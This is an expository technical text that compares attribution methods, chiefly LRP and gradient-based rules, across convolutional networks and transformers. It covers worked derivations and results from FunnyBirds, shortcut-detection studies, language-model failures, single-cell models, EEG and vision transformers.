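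The single deletion score compares two rankings of the parts, one by the total attribution on each part and the other by how much the logit drops when that part is removed. If $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, the score is $(1+\rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no correlation on average.

Target sensitivity tests whether the map changes with the class being explained. The experimenters choose two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. Each species' map should give more attribution to the pair that species shares than the other species' map does. Guessing would score 0.5.

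| Method | VGG-16, deletion | VGG-16, target | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-50, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The gradient methods are clearly sensitive to the class, but they rank the parts poorly. For Gradient × Input on ResNet-50, a deletion score of 0.54 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.08. Taking absolute values made Integrated Gradients less sensitive to the class on both networks, which suggests that the negative values help distinguish between species.

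Small differences in the table are unreliable. When Hesse and colleagues trained VGG-16 a second time, the target sensitivity of Gradient × Input changed by 0.07. The deletion score is also based on removing only one part at a time, so it can underrate redundant parts.

FunnyBirds does not settle the dispute about the modified rules, because Hesse and colleagues did not test Guided Backpropagation or any of the usual LRP rules for convolutional networks. The only LRP method they tested was a variant for vision transformers, which did well, scoring 0.74 for deletion and 0.95 for target sensitivity. Their results for Gradient × Input also apply to LRP-0. Running this test on the z+ rule, Guided Backpropagation and composite LRP would be valuable because it would measure their sensitivity to the class on natural-looking images with a known answer.

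### Shortcuts

People often use attribution maps to find out whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the object. Classifiers that rely on shortcuts are called "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language.

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied LRP to a classifier that recognized horses in a standard collection of photographs. The LRP maps highlighted a source tag in the corner of the image, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labeled the photograph "horse".

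The intervention provides stronger evidence than the map alone because it confirms that the classifier used what the map had identified, on a problem that nobody had planted. But the classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type of model rather than a deep neural network, and the researchers had to adapt LRP to it. The case therefore provides little evidence about which LRP rule is best for a ReLU network, or whether a gradient method would have found the same tag.

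A person also had to notice the tag and realize that it was suspicious. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried to make this easier by automatically grouping similar maps, so that an unusual strategy would stand out as its own cluster.

Later studies introduced the faults deliberately. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that attribution maps could reveal a classifier's reliance on the background but did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. Methods that modify backpropagation also failed to detect damaged weights in the upper layers, consistent with the randomization tests. People asked to judge whether a classifier was defective relied mainly on its predictions rather than on the maps.

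A follow-up by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied users who don't know in advance which shortcut to look for. The maps helped them little, especially with shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A map can show that the background mattered, but not that the blur was the reason. Some maps also pointed to a shortcut in classifiers that did not use it, so a user who finds a suspicious region still needs to alter that region and check whether the prediction changes.

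## Relevance propagation and gradients in transformers

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks with ReLUs, in which LRP-0 and Gradient × Input are the same method. Newer models for text, and many for images, are transformers, which contain operations that neither Guided Backpropagation nor the original LRP rules were designed for. Researchers have since written LRP rules for these operations, and LRP with these rules differs from Gradient × Input.

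### What a transformer computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and square patches in an image. It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates the vectors block by block. Each block has an attention layer, in which the tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. A skip connection bypasses each layer.

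The attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Its output for token $j$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$o_j=\sum_i A_{ji}\,v_i,\qquad A_{ji}=\frac{\exp(s_{ji})}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{jk})},\qquad s_{ji}=\frac{q_j\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of a query vector. The softmax turns the scores $s_{ji}$ into attention weights $A_{ji}$ that add up to 1. Unlike a convolutional layer, whose weights are fixed, an attention layer multiplies the values by weights that also depend on the input.

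Transformers also use layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector of $N$ numbers:

$$y_i=\frac{x_i-m}{\sigma}$$

The mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the vector itself, so a program can't merge this step into the preceding layer as it can with batch normalization.

### What happens to the older methods

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, and most transformers have none. Their feed-forward layers usually use GELU or SiLU instead, and the rule is ambiguous for these activations. Even in a transformer with ReLUs, the rule would filter only the signals that pass through the feed-forward layers, so negative signals could still reach the input through the attention layers and skip connections. The results below therefore do not include Guided Backpropagation.

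Gradient × Input is still well defined, but layer normalization changes what its values add up to. The products sum to the logit in a ReLU network without biases because the logit scales with the image. Doubling a vector before layer normalization changes nothing, because $m$ and $\sigma$ double as well (apart from the effect of a small stabilizing constant). If the network normalizes a vector just before computing the logit, the products for that vector must sum to zero:

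$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}=0$$

The vector (5, 1) has mean $m=3$ and standard deviation $\sigma=2$, so it normalizes to (1, −1). If the logit is the first entry of the normalized vector, small changes to the 5 or the 1 leave it at 1, so both derivatives are 0 and Gradient × Input returns (0, 0). But replacing the 5 with 0 lowers the logit from 1 to −1. The derivative does not reflect the effect of this larger change because the function is flat near (5, 1), and the same problem occurs wherever a function is flat.

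### Holding attention and normalization constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. What remains of both operations is linear, so LRP-0 applies. For a single component of the values and outputs, the attention rule is

$$R(v_i)=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}v_i}{o_j}\,R(o_j)$$

and the rule for layer normalization is

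$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij}-1/N)}{x_j-m}\,R(y_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. For the vector (5, 1), the normalization rule gives 5 · 0.5/2 = 1.25 and 1 · (−0.5)/2 = −0.25. The two shares add up to the logit of 1, and the larger one belongs to the number whose removal matters.

A program can get the same result without implementing these formulas by treating $A_{ji}$ and $\sigma$ as constants during automatic differentiation and computing Gradient × Input as usual. The results match for the same reason that LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input in ReLU networks.

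Under this rule, however, queries and keys receive no relevance. The map shows which values the network combined, given its attention pattern, but not why it had that pattern. If a word matters only because it directs attention to another word, the rule does not capture its effect in that layer.

### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) also propagate relevance through the softmax and the scores. At the product of weights and values, their method, AttnLRP, gives half the relevance to each factor:

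$$R(A_{ji})=\frac12\,\frac{A_{ji}v_i}{o_j}R(o_j),\qquad R(v_i)=\frac12\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}v_i}{o_j}R(o_j)$$

If the values have several components, the relevance of a weight is the sum over all of them. The softmax rule, for one output token, is

$$R(s_i)=s_i\Big(R(A_i)-A_i\sum_k R(A_k)\Big)$$

The relevance of each score is then split equally between the query and the key.

This softmax rule is just Gradient × Input. The softmax has the derivative $\partial A_k/\partial s_i=A_k(\delta_{ik}-A_i)$. If the signal arriving at weight $A_k$ is $g_k$, and $R(A_k)=A_kg_k$, multiplying the score by its derivative gives

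$$s_i\sum_k A_k(\delta_{ik}-A_i)\,g_k=s_i\Big(R(A_i)-A_i\sum_k R(A_k)\Big)$$

AttnLRP can therefore also be implemented as a modified Gradient × Input. The backward pass halves the signal wherever the model multiplies two input-dependent quantities, treats $\sigma$ as a constant, and replaces the derivative of an activation $f$ with $f(z)/z$.

An attention layer with one output shows how the methods differ. Two tokens have the values 4 and 2 and the keys 1 and 0, and the query is ln 3, or about 1.10. Without the $\sqrt d$ scaling, the scores are 1.10 and 0, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3.5.

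| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Query | Key 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output if set to zero | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Gradient × Input | 3 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 4.32 |
| Attention weights constant | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.96 |

Only the rule with constant attention weights conserves relevance, but it assigns none to the query, even though the query affects the output. AttnLRP includes the query but loses almost half the relevance. Gradient × Input comes closest to the actual drops in this single attention layer, so the argument for the new rules has to be based on normalization and on how errors build up over many layers, which only experiments on full networks can measure.

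The softmax rule also shares a flaw with Gradient × Input. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but the relevance of the scores changes from 0.21 and 0 to 0.39 and −0.19. Two networks that compute the same output can therefore get different maps.

### Failures of language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to study why language models make mistakes. Their method is also contrastive. For each failure, they found the first wrong token in the model's answer and a better alternative, then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits. The failures came from small Qwen3 models on benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, programming and tool use.

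In an appendix, they compared three methods on 60 randomly chosen failures. They masked the input tokens in order of attribution until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures "fixed" |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| LRP with the rules of Ali and colleagues | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The last figure corresponds to 58 of the 60 failures, so the methods differ more in the number of tokens than in the success rate. A failure counts as "fixed" if the model stopped preferring the wrong token, even if it didn't then give a correct answer. For example, masking the word "commas" in an instruction can change the next token without making the model follow the instruction.

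Tan and colleagues also used a weak baseline, and they did not test Gradient × Input or a random order. Their gradient baseline may have used gradient norms, since they cite the same paper for it as they cite elsewhere for norms. If so, part of LRP's lead may come from keeping the signs, as in the occlusion test by Samek and colleagues.

In one of their examples, a model had to write a travel plan for Japan in a Shakespearean style without commas, but it inserted a comma. The gradient put most weight on words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both forms of LRP put more on "not allowed" and "commas".

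Such maps were harder to interpret than to compute. The beginning-of-text token often received very high relevance because many tokens attend to it regardless of the text, and the researchers left it out when scaling the maps. Two annotators then independently judged whether the attributions explained each failure. At first they agreed on 71 per cent of the instruction-following cases, 50 per cent of the mathematics cases and 47 per cent of the programming cases. After they discussed the definitions, agreement on the programming cases rose to 88 per cent. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained.

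### Models of single cells

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) tested transformers that take a cell's gene activity as input. Cell2Sentence is a language model that receives gene names sorted by activity, and scGPT receives each gene's name together with its measured value. The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each model to recognize cell types and attributed the classifier's logit to the genes.

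They removed genes in two orders, from most to least relevant and the reverse, and recorded the logit after each step. The score is the area under the curve for the reverse order minus the area for the first:

$$\Delta A=A_{\text{least relevant first}}-A_{\text{most relevant first}}$$

A good ranking scores high because removing the least relevant genes should do little harm, while removing the most relevant ones should do a lot. Using both orders also makes the score less sensitive to the damage that any removal causes.

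| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT, blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| LRP with the attention rule of Ali and colleagues | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

This comparison is the most informative about the choice of backward rule because it includes Gradient × Input. On both Cell2Sentence models, that method did worse than a random order, so the genes it ranked lowest mattered more than those it ranked highest. LRP's advantage over Integrated Gradients was small on one model and large on the other two. The two attention rules performed similarly, and neither was best on all three models. In another model, which predicts how cells respond to genetic changes, switching attention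 rules barely changed the ranking, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of collecting the relevance.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this test to choose LRP for their study and then to choose the rules for each model, so the scores make the chosen versions look slightly better than they are. However, choosing between two similar rules can hardly explain the gap between LRP and Gradient × Input.

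They also worked with simulated cells in which they knew which genes regulate which others. As training progressed, the attributions recovered more of the known connections, and after five rounds they did better than attributions from networks with random weights. This is evidence that the attributions depend on what the network has learned, although the test measures agreement with a known answer rather than similarity between two maps. When the researchers assumed a more realistic, partial knowledge of the connections, the attributions matched the true network no better than randomly rewired versions of it. The attributions identified strongly affected genes but did not distinguish which ones the altered gene regulated directly.

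### Brain recordings

In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to LaBraM, a transformer for electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They trained it to tell whether a person was moving, or imagining moving, the left or the right fist. For their best model, they replaced ten electrode signals one after another, starting with the most relevant, and averaged the change in the logit over 596 recordings.

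| Order of removal | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.804 | 0.860 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.271 |

LRP's average is more than twice that of Gradient × Input, but its standard deviation across recordings is larger than the average, so LRP's ranking was probably of little use for some of them. If the recordings were independent, the uncertainty of LRP's average would be about 0.035. But the test recordings come from about a tenth of the study's 106 participants, and recordings from one person resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. Part of LRP's lead may come from the LRP-γ rule, which Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used in the convolutional layers before the attention layers.

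They also checked LRP on a task with a known answer. Heartbeats leave a trace in EEG signals that is strongest near the heart. When they trained the model to detect heartbeats, LRP placed almost all relevance on the electrode closest to the heart in all five training runs, although the sign of the relevance differed between runs. They did not report results for the gradient methods on this task.

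On the fist task, the maps suggested that the models used a shortcut. Models that failed on new people relied on electrodes near the eyes, possibly because a marker on the left or right of the screen told participants which fist to use. Successful models relied on electrodes at the temples, which the researchers also associate with eye movements rather than the hands. Retraining without those electrodes lowered the median accuracy over 20 runs each from 73.6 to 53.0 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This intervention supports the maps, as removing the source tag did for the horse classifier.

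The researchers in all three studies wanted to use LRP and compared it with gradients mainly to justify that choice. Tan and colleagues chose AttnLRP largely because of the results in its original paper, and Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues relied on earlier comparisons that used other kinds of network. All three studies evaluate attributions by removing parts of the input. The only other measure, used by Tan and colleagues, is how concentrated the attributions are, which does not show whether they are accurate. LRP ranked inputs better than the gradient baselines tested in all three studies, but these results share the weaknesses of occlusion tests.

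### Vision transformers

*Playing the Network Backward* compares more methods on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using the same 565 photographs and tests as for its convolutional networks. Its researchers work at institutes that include Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin, where much of the work on LRP originated. For methods with adjustable settings, the table uses the settings chosen using object outlines unless otherwise noted. The last column shows the largest change in a map when the image changes slightly.

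| Method | Share inside outline | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Patch test (lower is better) | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 6.033 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 5.029 | 0.597 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 4.451 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 4.582 | 0.456 |
| LRP-α2β1, fixed setting | 0.509 | 6.97 | 4.854 | 0.166 |

AttnLRP and LRP-γ beat both gradient methods on all four measures, and neither LRP method is clearly better than the other. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the attention rule, because AttnLRP also used a form of LRP-γ in its linear layers.

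A separate experiment in the paper isolates the effect of holding the attention weights constant. With the weights held constant, the paper's own method, a variant of LRP-αβ that concentrates relevance on the strongest routes, placed 71.1 per cent of its attribution inside the object, compared with 62.4 per cent when it used the ordinary gradient through the attention layers. This supports the approach of Ali and colleagues, but only as measured by agreement with object outlines. In pixel flipping, the same method scored 7.48, worse than SmoothGrad, so a map can fit the object better and still be worse at predicting the effect of removing pixels.

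### Randomizing a transformer

The researchers also ran the cascading randomization test on ViT-B/16. After they had randomized all the weights, the maps from LRP-α2β1 still had a rank correlation of 0.454, in absolute value, with the original maps, the highest of any method they tested. The correlation is far from 1, so the maps did change, but they kept a good deal of their original structure.

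LRP-α2β1's maps also changed the least when the image was slightly perturbed. This stability, usually taken as a sign of robustness, counts in a method's favour only if the map also changes when the network does, because a method that always returned the same map would be perfectly stable.

The paper then looks behind the maps. It describes the backward pass as a set of routes from the logit to the pixels, each with a probability. If $P$ and $Q$ are the route probabilities in two networks, the Hellinger distance between them is

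$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_{\text{routes}}\sqrt{P\,Q}}$$

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks share no route. If a trained network sends everything through neuron 1 to a certain pixel, and a random network sends everything through neuron 2 to the same pixel, their maps are identical but the distance is 1.

The distance rose as soon as the researchers randomized the first layer and levelled off near its value for fully random networks, even where the maps kept their structure. They conclude that the backward calculation depends on the weights and that reducing the calculation to a map loses this dependence. However, users see only the map. New random weights also almost inevitably change the routes, so a large distance does not show that the original routes contained useful information about the prediction.

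On convolutional networks, LRP-α2β1 lost most information about the upper layers, but this result does not necessarily carry over to AttnLRP or the rules of Ali and colleagues. Transformer rules that use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the linear layers keep positive and negative contributions in proportion. The theorem about chains of non-negative matrices therefore does not apply to them, and their maps should depend more on the class. Consistent with this, the LRP variant for vision transformers in the FunnyBirds experiment was clearly sensitive to the class.
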